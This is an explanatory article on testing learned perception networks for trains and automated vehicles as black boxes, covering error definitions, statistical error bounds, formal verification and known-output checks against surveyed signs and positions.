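# Black-box testing of learned perception with known outputs at known locations

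## What is tested when a perception network is treated as a black box?

A perception network is a trained neural network that turns sensor data into statements about a vehicle's surroundings, such as "speed sign, 80, 40 m ahead". An automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, over a large collection of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Because engineers do not write the rules themselves, nobody can check the network by reading it line by line. Driverless trains, automated cars and aircraft that taxi by camera all need this kind of perception, and someone has to show that it works well enough for each use.

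In a black-box test, engineers examine only a network's inputs and outputs, not its parameters. One version uses places that surveyors have already measured. For example, a train approaches a speed sign whose position and number are on file, and the engineers compare the network's output with the file. Repeating this comparison over many signs and journeys lets them calculate a limit on how often the network is wrong. The scope of that limit depends on assumptions that are easy to make without noticing.

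### World, image and output

Ozerov and Okhotnikov (2023), in *Computer Vision as Part of an Advanced Train Control System*, describe a train perception system that takes input from video cameras, thermal cameras, short-range ultrasound, and lidars, which measure distance with laser light. The cameras and lidars need to work up to 50 or 100 m ahead on shunting engines, 500 or 600 m on commuter trains, and 1,000 or 1,500 m on long-range trains. Onboard computers process the signals in real time, and the train control system then whistles, slows down or brakes. According to Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the sensors on an automated car are typically camera, radar and lidar, and the output is a "world model", usually a list of the objects around the car, which goes to the software that plans the car's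 path. The network in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) does a narrower job, predicting the position of the railway tracks from a picture taken from a train.

The state of the world, the image and the network's output are three different things. Suppose a sign with the number 80 stands at kilometre 31.4. That is a state of the world, and it stays the same for years. The image is the grid of pixel values that a camera records from one spot at one moment, and the output is whatever the network computes from that grid. Knowing the position is enough to establish which sign is there, but not to predict the image, because the camera records different pixels from the same spot at noon, with the sun low behind the sign, in rain, or with an insect on the lens. A single spot can produce far too many images for anyone to try them all.

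The network receives information about the sign only through the pixels, so a change in the pixels can change the output even when the scene does not change. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* demonstrates this with railway images altered to make the predicted track position as inaccurate as possible, although the track itself has not moved. A search for the worst case shows that the output *can* go wrong in this way, but not how often it would in service, since a camera may seldom or never record the images the search finds.

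The way engineers supply the input determines which parts of the system they test. If they feed stored images to a network, they test only the step from image to output. If they drive past a real sign and compare the output with the survey, they test the whole chain, including the lens, the sensor and the camera's mounting angle. Hoss and colleagues draw the wider boundary, defining the perception subsystem as the mounting positions, sensors and software together, with weather and light acting on it from outside. Under this definition, if a train passes a sign in dense fog and the system gives no output, the system has failed the check, even if no network could have found the number in those pixels. This seems the right boundary for safety, since the train needs the speed limit in fog too. However, engineers cannot tell from a failed check alone what to repair.

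Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, contrasts black-box testing with white-box testing, where the tester has a model of the system and can use it to choose revealing tests and to reason about cases that no test has covered. He holds that, given current knowledge, only black-box testing works for neural networks. One can calculate how an input passes through a network's layers, but the structure is too complex and nonlinear to yield a model that anyone could reason with.

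Some methods do look inside the network. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) mention several in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. One measures what share of the network's internal units a set of tests activates. Another uses the network's structure to divide up the space of possible images, and its inventors showed that it works on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Wiesbrock and Großmann doubt that it extends to complex images, and railway scenes are much more complex than handwritten digits. These methods are still some way from providing a model that could replace testing on the line.

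Sifakis also states a limitation of black-box testing. A single wrong output can refute a claim about all inputs, such as "the output is correct for every image of this sign", but no number of correct outputs can establish it. Someone who wants a positive claim from black-box tests therefore has to settle for a weaker one about how often errors occur.

### What counts as an error

Engineers have to define an error before they can count errors. Hoss and colleagues sort the uncertainties in a world model into state, existence and classification. The system may underestimate another vehicle's speed (state), miss the vehicle altogether (existence), or class a pedestrian as a cyclist (classification). Existence errors also include "ghosts", which are objects in the output that are not there in reality. Checks at known signs are good at catching misses. They catch ghosts only if the engineers also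 check the outputs from the stretches between signs, and only if the survey is complete, because otherwise a sign missing from the survey could be mistaken for a ghost.

Some errors are also worse than others. Braband's *Machine learning for safety related decisions in railway automation?* starts from the simplest recognition problem on a railway, whether a signal is red or green. Reading a red signal as green may send a train into danger, while reading a green signal as red stops a train unnecessarily, which wastes time and money. A single error rate that combines the two doesn't show how often the dangerous error occurs.

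No measured distance is ever exactly right, so for quantities like this an error means an output that differs from the correct one by more than a set tolerance. Developers often judge a detected object by the rectangle that the network draws around it, and they compare that rectangle with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. Europe's Rail's *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, lists scores at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 among its measures. If two rectangles are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, they share three quarters of a rectangle and together cover one and a quarter, so the ratio is 0.6. The same output is then a correct detection at the 0.5 threshold and an error at 0.75. The tolerance has to be fixed before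 the test, because someone who picks it afterwards can remove many errors by choosing a looser one.

An encounter is one approach to one object, and it counts as one reading, however many frames (single pictures) the camera records. A train at 100 km/h covers about 28 m in a second, so if a sign is visible over the last 200 m, the approach lasts about seven seconds, and a camera that takes 25 frames a second records about 180 frames. These are not 180 separate tests, because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before, and a smear on the lens that spoils one will spoil the next.

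Condensing the frames into a single answer requires a rule, which, like the tolerance, has to be set beforehand. Suppose the correct output is "80", and the network outputs "80" in 170 frames and "60" in the other ten. The reading is correct under a majority rule, but it is an error if the train control system would have acted on the first "60" it received. The sensible rule matches how the train uses the output.

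### Who supplies the correct answer?

Hoss and colleagues adopt a definition of testing that includes a criterion the system should meet, a metric that quantifies it, a scenario, and a reference, meaning knowledge of the ideal result. In Sifakis's scheme, the oracle is the part of the test set-up that compares each output with the correct output and gives a verdict. The oracle may be an algorithm or a human expert.

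A test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. For much ordinary software the oracle is simple, and a few lines of code can confirm that a program has sorted a list correctly. There is no such shortcut for camera images, because a program that could reliably work out the correct answer from the image would be a better perception system than the one under test. For most images, somebody therefore has to provide the correct answer. Wiesbrock and Großmann count this oracle problem among the main reasons why traditional software testing does not carry over to machine learning.

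Ozerov and Okhotnikov note that annotators normally create the correct outputs by hand, which is laborious. Annotators also make mistakes. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital rail operation, developed software that searches annotated sensor data for ten typical kinds of error. The output that the tester takes as correct is therefore better called a *reference answer*, because when the network disagrees with it, the reference may be wrong.

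Another option is to use a second, better set of sensors observing the same scene as the reference. Hoss and colleagues use this arrangement to explain their scheme, but someone then has to verify that the second set is accurate. The tester can also do without the correct answer and check only that the outputs are consistent with each other. If a network reads a sign as "80" in one image and "60" in a slightly brighter copy, at least one output is wrong. Wiesbrock and Großmann report that this approach, metamorphic testing, is a common response to the oracle problem. However, a network that outputs "60" for both images passes even if the correct answer is "80".

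Fixed objects at surveyed positions make it possible to test a perception network without anyone looking at the images to find the correct answers. A surveyed position is a place whose coordinates, and those of the fixed objects visible from it, have been measured independently of the network under test. If the train's own location is also known, the correct output for those objects is known before the train arrives. Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024), in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, propose this for railways, where signals, control cabinets and overhead-line masts have recorded track coordinates. They describe the system under test as a black box "with perfectly known outputs at an absolutely known spatial coordinate". They add that if such objects appear often enough, one can calculate the probability that the algorithm makes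 no error, but they do not calculate it. A *known-output check* compares the network's output at a surveyed position with the output that is correct according to the survey.

### Sixty signs and fifty journeys

An invented example helps show what such checks are worth. A train runs on a 120 km line with 60 fixed signs, and surveyors have recorded the position and content of each. The train travels the full line 50 times and passes every sign once per journey, which gives 3,000 readings. None of them is wrong under the tolerance and counting rule that the engineers fixed in advance.

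This is a good result, but it does not show that the error rate is zero. If the readings are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of the result of another, a network with an error rate of one in 10,000 encounters would still get through 3,000 of them without a mistake about three times in four. The engineers can compute a 95% confidence bound, which here is an upper limit on the error rate. If they repeated the entire trial many times, with another 50 journeys and a newly calculated limit each time, the limit would be at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of the trials. This does not mean that the one limit they actually obtained has a 95% probability of being correct.

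The true error rate also depends on which conditions the network meets in service and how often. Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is permitted to operate. For a road vehicle, Sifakis lists road types, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic rules. The operating profile adds the frequency with which each place, type of object and condition occurs in service. Wiesbrock and Großmann require test cases to reflect the distribution of real scenes, because otherwise the percentage of correct outputs describes the test set and not the service. If all 50 journeys took place in June but the line also runs in snow, the 3,000 readings fall within the domain but miss part of the profile, and a network that fails at every snow-covered sign could have produced the same error-free record.

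The most modest claim the engineers can make is about the next journey on the same line, past the same 60 signs. To state the *probability of no error*, here the probability that all 60 readings are right, they have to assume that the next journey is like the previous 50. A claim about another line is bolder, because the network has never produced an output for any of the signs there. Those signs may be of the same type, but they have different backgrounds and lighting, and some may be partly hidden by trees.

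Ozerov and Okhotnikov require a train's vision system to recognise people of different ages, animals, fallen trees and vehicles as well as the railway's own equipment. Hoss and colleagues focus their review on other road users rather than traffic signs and road infrastructure, which suggests that the danger for cars lies mainly with other road users. No surveyor can record in advance where a person will be standing, and none of the 3,000 readings is of a person. To draw conclusions about people from those readings, the engineers need a separate reason to think that success with signs carries over.

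## Why can a perception network not be tested completely?

If engineers could show a perception network every image it might receive, and knew the correct output for each, they would need no statistics. Some devices can be tested this way. Sifakis gives the example of combinatorial circuits, digital hardware whose output depends only on its current inputs. A circuit with 20 on/off inputs has $2^{20}$ input patterns, about a million, and a computer can try them all in seconds. A digital image is also a finite list of numbers, so complete testing is conceivable, but whether it is feasible depends on how many possible images there are.

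### Counting the images

Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, take images of 512 by 512 pixels as an example, where each pixel can have any of $2^{24}$ colours. Such an image has 262,144 pixels, so the number of different images is

$$(2^{24})^{262{,}144} = 2^{6{,}291{,}456} \approx 10^{1{,}893{,}917}.$$

Written out, this number would fill more than 600 pages. A computer testing a million images a second would test about $3 \times 10^{22}$ in a billion years. Smaller images don't help much, since even a 30 by 30 pixel cut-out of a sign allows about $10^{6{,}502}$ possibilities.

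Nearly all of these images are noise, like the picture on an untuned television, and no camera on a train will ever record them. Leaving them out shrinks the problem enormously, but too many images remain to test them all. Suppose someone describes the approach to one sign by ten factors, such as distance, height of the sun, rain and dirt on the lens, and allows ten levels for each. That makes $10^{10}$ combinations, which a camera taking 25 pictures a second would need nearly 13 years to record. This covers only one sign and only the factors that somebody thought of, which leave out details such as the position of each raindrop on the lens.

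Nobody can list the realistic images or define exactly which images are realistic. A program that could decide whether any given grid of pixels might be a photograph of a railway would itself be a perception system, and it would also need testing. If each of the 786,432 colour values in one photograph (three per pixel) can go up by one step, go down by one step, or stay the same, there are up to $3^{786{,}432}$ possible images, about $10^{375{,}223}$, and a person would see no difference between them. Ordinary sensor noise can easily shift values by this much, so even after excluding images that look like television noise, there are far too many to test around a single photograph.

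The count above applies only if the output depends on a single image. Many perception systems also use earlier frames, for example to follow an object while a mast briefly hides it, so their input is a sequence of images. With 25 frames there are about $10^{47{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences. If the system's memory has no fixed length, the number of possible sequences is infinite, so Sifakis restricts exhaustive black-box testing to systems without memory and with finitely many inputs.

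### Why ordinary software is easier

Ordinary programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Testers cope because the specification and the code divide the inputs into classes. Suppose a train's control software must brake when the speed exceeds 80 km/h. A programmer writes this as a single comparison, so every speed above 80 follows the same path through the code. If the program passes at 79, 80, 81 and 200, the tester has good reason to think it also works at 143.

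Standards for safety-critical software build on this structure. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe the example of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, whose requirements include modified condition/decision coverage. Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For instance, take the rule "brake if the train is moving and either the signal is red or the speed is too high". There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough:

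| Moving? | Signal red? | Speed too high? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |

The top two rows differ only in the signal, the middle two only in the speed, and the top and bottom rows only in whether the train is moving. This only partly solves the problem of the count, because if the programmer forgot that the speed sensor can fail, the code has no branch for that case, and tests built from the code will not reveal the omission.

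A trained network lacks these classes because nobody wrote its rules. The program that runs it has lines of code, but they mostly multiply and add, and processing a single image may run all of them. The network's parameters distinguish an 80 from a 60. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a "semantic gap" between the function that developers intend and the function that they specify, and argues that this gap prevents developers from guaranteeing that the network behaves as intended in every situation.

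If a tester defines a class of images, such as all those in which a person would read "80", a correct output for one image doesn't guarantee correct outputs for the others, even those that look identical. Adversarial examples show this, because they are pairs of images of which the network gets one right and the other wrong, although the oracle, which judges the test's outputs, cannot tell them apart. Forsberg and colleagues note that changes invisible to people can make a network fail completely. Sifakis thinks testers could relax the requirement of equal results within a class if they found statistical criteria for what causes such failures, but that would be a step away from proof.

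### What passes and failures can establish

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, work out which claims black-box tests can settle. In their simplest model, a system is the set of all input-output pairs it can produce, and a test reveals some of these pairs. A *prohibition* is a requirement that still holds when pairs are removed from the set, such as "never output a wrong number for this sign". An *obligation* is one that still holds when pairs are added, such as "be able to output 80 for this sign".

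One wrong output refutes the prohibition, because every system that can produce that output violates it. One correct output proves the obligation, but correct outputs cannot prove the prohibition, since a system that sometimes produces a wrong output could have produced the same correct ones during testing. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that this holds for every prohibition that at least one conceivable system violates, even if the tester could run infinitely many tests. Their result does not depend on the number of inputs, because a black box may respond differently the next time it receives the same input, and past tests cannot rule this out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, but his reason was that programs have too many inputs.

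If the tester assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, then one test per input is enough. Forsberg and colleagues point out that a network that no longer learns during operation is deterministic, so the only remaining obstacle with stored images is their enormous number. The assumption helps much less when a train passes a real sign, because the camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice. Torabi Dashti and Basin class determinism as a prohibition ("never give two different outputs for one input"), so black-box tests can refute it but not confirm it. The tester therefore has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the system's design.

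They also discuss the assumption of uniformity, which lets a tester extend the result for a few inputs to a whole class. The tester of the braking rule assumed uniformity for speeds above 80 and justified this by the code. Adversarial examples are direct evidence against uniformity for images that look alike.

To detect a missed sign, a known-output check needs a deadline as well as a tolerance. No finite recording can refute the requirement that the network outputs "80" at some point, because the output might still come later. If the network must output "80" before the train passes the sign, the recording shows whether it did as soon as the train has passed.

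Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, takes existing research to suggest that counterexamples to a learned system's correctness can always be found. He mentions a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, and argues that one such failure does not make the system defective, since users may be satisfied with one error in 10,000 cases. If he is right, engineers expect the claim that a network is always correct to be false before they run any test. They therefore learn little from a counterexample, cannot prove the claim, and need to know how often the network fails.

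### Counting active units

Since networks have no branches to count, one remedy is to count the simple computing units they consist of, often called neurons. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is thus either on or off, a little like a branch in a program. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test image switches on, by analogy with the share of code lines that a set of tests executes.

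Wiesbrock also reviews refinements of this idea. Ma and colleagues consider how strongly a unit responds relative to the units around it. Sun and colleagues adapt the aviation rule about conditions and decisions, so that tests must show how groups of units that respond to simple features affect groups that respond to complex ones.

All of these measures require inside access, because testers have to read the value of every unit while the network runs. Basic neuron coverage is practical even for large networks, since testers can count the active units of any network they can run. However, it is very weak evidence of correctness. If 20 images switch on every unit, coverage is 100% whether the 20 outputs are right or wrong. The combinations of active units also matter. ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks to give aircraft turn advisories that avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, which allows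 up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Many of these patterns cannot occur, but a handful of inputs could still switch on every unit while producing almost none of the patterns that can.

Wiesbrock holds that these measures can indicate systematic errors but do not address the proof of validity. This seems right. A unit that stays off throughout a test may indicate a kind of scene missing from the test images, but high coverage does not prove validity or provide an error rate.

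### Proofs about a network

Formal verification can prove that a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of a yearly competition between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. For example, the organisers may supply a photograph, let every colour value rise or fall by up to 1/255 of its full range, and ask whether the network's answer can change. The tool either proves that it cannot, finds an input for which it does, or runs out of time.

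Many tools do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit's first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its second lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the unit computes twice the first minus three times the second. The smallest result is $2(0.4) - 3(0.2) = 0.2$ and the largest is $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$, so the unit is on for every input in the set. The tool repeats this layer by layer. If the final score for "80" is always higher than every other score, the proof is complete.

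The ranges become too wide because simple range arithmetic treats related values as independent. If two units both carry the same value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but this arithmetic gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both 2025 and 2026, uses linear bounds to preserve more of these relationships. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a certain unit being on or off. Each split can double the number of cases, so the tool may run out of time on a large network.

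A successful proof covers far more images than testing could. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a proof covering changes of up to one step in every value applies to as many as $3^{3{,}072}$ images, about $10^{1{,}465}$. In effect, the tool has proved uniformity for one small class of images. To do this, it needs a file containing the complete network, including all the parameters. One competitor, SobolBox, which came last of the seven ranked tools in 2025, works as a black box by sampling inputs and looking for violations. When it finds none, its developer calls the verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

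The competition's problems also give an idea of the network sizes that researchers are attempting. Kaulen and colleagues list these among others:

| Network | Parameters | Input | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 numbers | regular |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 32 × 32 pixels | regular |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 32 × 32 pixels | extended |
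| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | extended |
| VGG16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 values | extended |

A problem can be on this list without any tool having solved it. A problem enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The traffic signs, the transformers and VGG16 got fewer votes than that, which suggests that many tools were not ready for them. The transformers are also much smaller versions of the networks people use in practice, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Finding objects in a scene is even harder. The competition's version of YOLO, a family of networks that locate and name objects, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, far fewer than a railway camera needs to read a sign hundreds of metres away. Its main part is also much smaller than the original's.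 Tools must prove that at least one of its rectangles still finds the same object after small changes to the image.

The competition problems that allow small changes to one photograph do not cover the same sign in snow, or from ten metres closer. Some researchers address this by attaching a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool only has to search the five numbers that control the whole picture. The proof then covers only the images that the generator can draw, so somebody still has to show that these include the camera's images. Proofs that divide a vehicle's possible positions into small tiles need the same check.

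A proof about a network also does not automatically hold for the chip that runs it on the train. Verification algorithms often reason about exact real numbers, while computers round and may get a slightly different result when they add the same numbers in a different order. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed for this by accepting violations within a tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the loosened one. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers check the inputs without any tolerance and mark separately any case in which the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline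 cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network, though this rarely matters for an output far from the border.

Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". Verification is already useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For large networks, some developers of verification tools have moved away from proof. NNV's developers, for example, added a statistical method that works better on larger networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

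### Exchanging proof for probability

A tester who has access only to inputs and outputs cannot use any of these proofs and has to rely on probability instead. Forsberg and colleagues hold that engineers can confirm a network's results only statistically, and Sifakis considers statistical validation the only realistic approach. The tester can then claim that the network misreads at most a stated share of the signs it encounters in service, but not that it reads every sign correctly. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory does not rule out such a claim, because they expressly exclude probabilistic guarantees from its scope.

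With this change, the number of possible images no longer matters. The precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollsters ask, and hardly at all on whether the country has five million inhabitants or 500 million. Likewise, 3,000 independent readings without an error give the same bound whether the camera could record $10^{10}$ different images or $10^{1{,}893{,}917}$. Instead of listing the images, a tester can draw them at random from a stored collection or let a train collect them as it runs. But the bound applies to the service only if the test follows the operating profile.

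Schnitzer and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that established procedures such as black-box testing are impossible for these systems. They argue that researchers still do not know how finely to specify a train's operating conditions, and that a cautious specification would require an impractically large number of test samples. Their conclusion is convincing if the tester wants a separate, statistically sound result for every finely described situation. It is too strong for an average over many journeys, because a situation that makes up a millionth of the encounters can add at most a millionth to the overall error rate, even if the network fails every time. However, a low average does not protect passengers whose train meets a situation in which the network fails.

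Rare errors also limit what testing can show. Sifakis considers it practically impossible for random testing to guarantee fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, the kind of rate safety-critical systems may need. Black-box tests can support a weaker guarantee, but even that requires the tester to know the correct output for every image in the sample.

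## How does a surveyed position supply the correct answer?

For a known-output check, a computer uses the vehicle's position and the survey to calculate where each fixed object should appear in the image. The "80" sign at kilometre 31.4 of the example line is one such object.

### One check, step by step

The engineers first need the train's position and heading at the moment the camera records the image, from a source that does not use the network under test. Satellite navigation is the obvious candidate. Real-time kinematic (RTK) correction makes it more accurate by using measurements from a fixed station, and *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of up to 1 cm for two test cars that used it. Ordinary receivers are much less accurate. *Path-Constrained State Estimation for Rail Vehicles* (von Einem, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2023) describes a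 system on trams in Zurich that combined a standard receiver with motion estimates from a camera and inertial sensors, and restricted the estimated position to mapped tracks. The root mean square error was 4.78 m, and the best score for identifying the right track was 94.9%. Because a tram cannot leave its rails, the track map also supplied the heading.

The computer then looks up the objects that the survey lists ahead of the train and projects each one into the camera's view. In the simplest camera model, an object $X$ metres to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres ahead appears

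$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels to the right of the image centre, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 2{,}000$, a sign 3 m to the right and 50 m ahead should appear $2{,}000 \times 3/50 = 120$ pixels right of centre. If the sign is 0.6 m wide, its image is 24 pixels wide.

If the assumed position is 1 m too far to one side, the sign's expected place in the image moves by $2{,}000 \times 1/50 = 40$ pixels. A heading error of 1 degree changes the angle to the sign from 3.43 to 4.43 degrees, and $2{,}000 \times \tan 4.43^\circ$ is about 155, a shift of 35 pixels. An error of 1 m along the track shifts the expected place by only about 2 pixels, since $2{,}000 \times 3/49$ is about 122.

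| | Sign 50 m ahead | Sign 400 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from 1 m error along the track | 2 pixels | under 0.1 pixels |
| Shift from 1 m error sideways | 40 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Shift from 1 degree heading error | 35 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Width of the sign in the image | 24 pixels | 3 pixels |

At long range, the heading is therefore the harder requirement to meet. A one-degree error shifts an object's expected position sideways by 0.87 m at 50 m, but by 7 m at 400 m. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) includes a warning about this effect. The camera's mounting angle matters as much as the train's heading. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues calibrated their sensors with a cone carrying a reflective marker. They measured its position to 2 cm at several spots, marked the reflector by hand in the images and lidar data, and computed the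 sensor positions and angles that fitted best.

Before the comparison, the engineers have to decide whether the network should detect the sign at this distance. H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, cite a British requirement that drivers can perceive a signal 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, or 220 to 440 m away at 125 mph. In a small trial, they trained a common type of detector on *OSDaR23* (2023), a public collection of railway recordings, and it produced no valid detection in images of green signals 400 m away. If the engineers in the example tested only signs at least 20 pixels wide, they would never test beyond 60 m, and they would not record failures like this one, even though the train still needs to detect the signal at that distance.

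A parked train may also hide the sign. Hoss asks testers to define in advance what counts as an occlusion and whether the system has to cope with it. Someone must then apply the rule, for instance using lidar data, without seeing the network's output, because a tester who looks for obstructions only after a miss will excuse some real errors.

Finally, the computer compares the output's class and location with the survey. If the network outputs "80" in the right place before the deadline, the engineers record a pass. They record an error for "60", for no output, or for an "80" that is too far from the expected place. If the position was too uncertain or something hid the sign, they record "no valid check".

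The location tolerance has to be wider than the uncertainty of the reference. With a heading error of 1 degree, even a perfect network's rectangle would not overlap the expected one, so the engineers would record a missed sign and a false detection. They can widen the tolerance, but then a neighbouring sign may count as the right one. If the network also outputs the distance to the sign, the 1 m error along the track, which barely mattered in the image, makes the expected distance wrong by the full 1 m.

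Without a survey, missed signs are harder to catch. In the shunting project behind *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), a monitor checks the signs the network recognises, and the developers rely on other measures for signs the network misses.

The engineers should also report how many checks were invalid, and where. Satellite reception fails in tunnels and between tall buildings, and a camera-based position system may fail in fog. If the network also makes more errors in these conditions, the remaining checks will overstate its accuracy.

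### What a survey can and cannot contain

Railways suit this method well. H and colleagues describe them as repeatable environments where the layout of a given line stays fixed and only weather, light and occasional obstacles vary. A survey can record the signs, masts, platforms and track geometry. Roads have similar objects, and *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes maps in which signs, traffic lights and poles are three-dimensional shapes that line up with the pixels of calibrated camera images. The maps classify signs by 220 German traffic codes, of which 120 occur in the data, and assign each sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs.

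The vehicle's own offset from a surveyed line also has a known value. If the survey contains the centreline of a runway and an RTK receiver places the aircraft's reference point 0.42 m to the right of it, the correct output is 0.42 m. An output of 0.35 m is off by 7 cm. This check doesn't require a sign nearby, so engineers can make it anywhere along the runway.

Testers can also place targets themselves, such as a dummy or a box at a measured point. Hoss and colleagues note that proving grounds allow specific scenarios, but each one takes a lot of work and may lack realism, for example when testers try to reproduce rain.

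The survey does not include people, other vehicles or debris. Testers can track a volunteer with a satellite receiver in a backpack, but Hoss and colleagues point out that the backpack changes how the person looks to the sensors. Testers also cannot use the survey to identify ghost detections of these objects. If the network outputs "person" beside the track, the absence of a person from the survey does not show that the output is wrong.

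### Signals that change

The survey gives a signal's position but not its colour, so the engineers also need a record of which colour the signal showed at each moment, on the same clock as the camera. *Real-World Data Inspired Interactive Connected Traffic Scenario Generation* (2024) describes such a record for a road intersection, where the signal controller broadcasts the state of each group of lights and a database stores the messages.

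A camera sees a traffic light change slightly after the controller sends the command. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) reports an average fixed delay of 142 milliseconds in an experiment that switched a light to yellow as a car approached. The delay included the relay, the lamp's turn-on time, and buffering in the satellite logger. High-speed video showed that the car could be up to 4.5 m from the intended point when the light changed. A simple precaution is to record "no valid check" for images taken close to a change, with a margin longer than the timing uncertainty.

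Some developers without access to the controller infer the light's colour from traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) labels a light as green if vehicles are moving through the intersection on the lane it controls. When a driver crosses just after the light turns red, the label may wrongly remain green. The test would then count an error against a network that correctly outputs "red" and pass one that outputs "green", which is the dangerous mistake that a safety test most needs to catch.

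### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the railway replaces the "80" sign with a "60" and nobody updates the survey. The engineers then check every journey against the same outdated entry. If the network reads the new sign correctly on all 50 journeys, they record 50 false errors in 3,000 readings, or 1.7%. If it outputs "80" each time, they record 50 false passes.

People also make mistakes when they create the map. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) reports a left-turn lane that was labelled with the light for traffic going straight. Two lights occupied the same spot on the two-dimensional map, and the person labelling it had apparently selected the wrong one. A survey that includes heights makes this mistake easier to avoid.

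Aerial photographs offer one way to check a map's geometry. *A Unified Benchmark for Aerial-Enhanced Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares road markings in official aerial photographs with the same markings in lidar data from a vehicle. Across 50 scenes, the mean offset was 0.10 m and the largest was 0.29 m. The largest offset would move the example sign by up to 12 pixels at 50 m, which is half the sign's width.

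Clock offsets add another error, because the recorded position must be where the object was when the image was taken. According to *CATS-V2V* (2025), an offset of 20 milliseconds misplaces an object by 40 cm at a relative speed of 72 km/h. A train at 100 km/h moves 2.8 m in a tenth of a second. Hoss recommends that testers state how they interpolate between measurements with different time stamps.

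Satellite positions can also be wrong. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, note that buildings can block or reflect the signals, and a reflected signal travels further than the receiver's calculation allows for. Attackers can also jam or spoof the signals. Jamming drowns out the satellites, and if the receiver reports that it has no position, the engineers only lose a check. Spoofing is worse, because the attacker transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a plausible but wrong position. The computer then looks up the wrong part of the survey and checks for signs that are not there.

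Von Einem and colleagues' software rejects satellite measurements that lie too far from the track. This would catch a false position in a field beside the line, but not one 500 m further along the same straight track. To confirm the position independently, engineers can compare the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance calculated from the wheels' rotations, or use balises, which are beacons fixed to the track. Navigation engineers also calculate a *protection level*, a limit that the position error should exceed only with a small stated probability. If this limit is larger than the error the check can tolerate, the check is not valid.

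Some reference errors will remain, and the engineers can allow for them if they know how common they are. Take a signal that is either red or green. Let $e$ be the share of readings in which the network is wrong and $r$ the share in which the reference is wrong, and assume for now that these mistakes are independent of each other. The network and the reference disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

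$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}.$$

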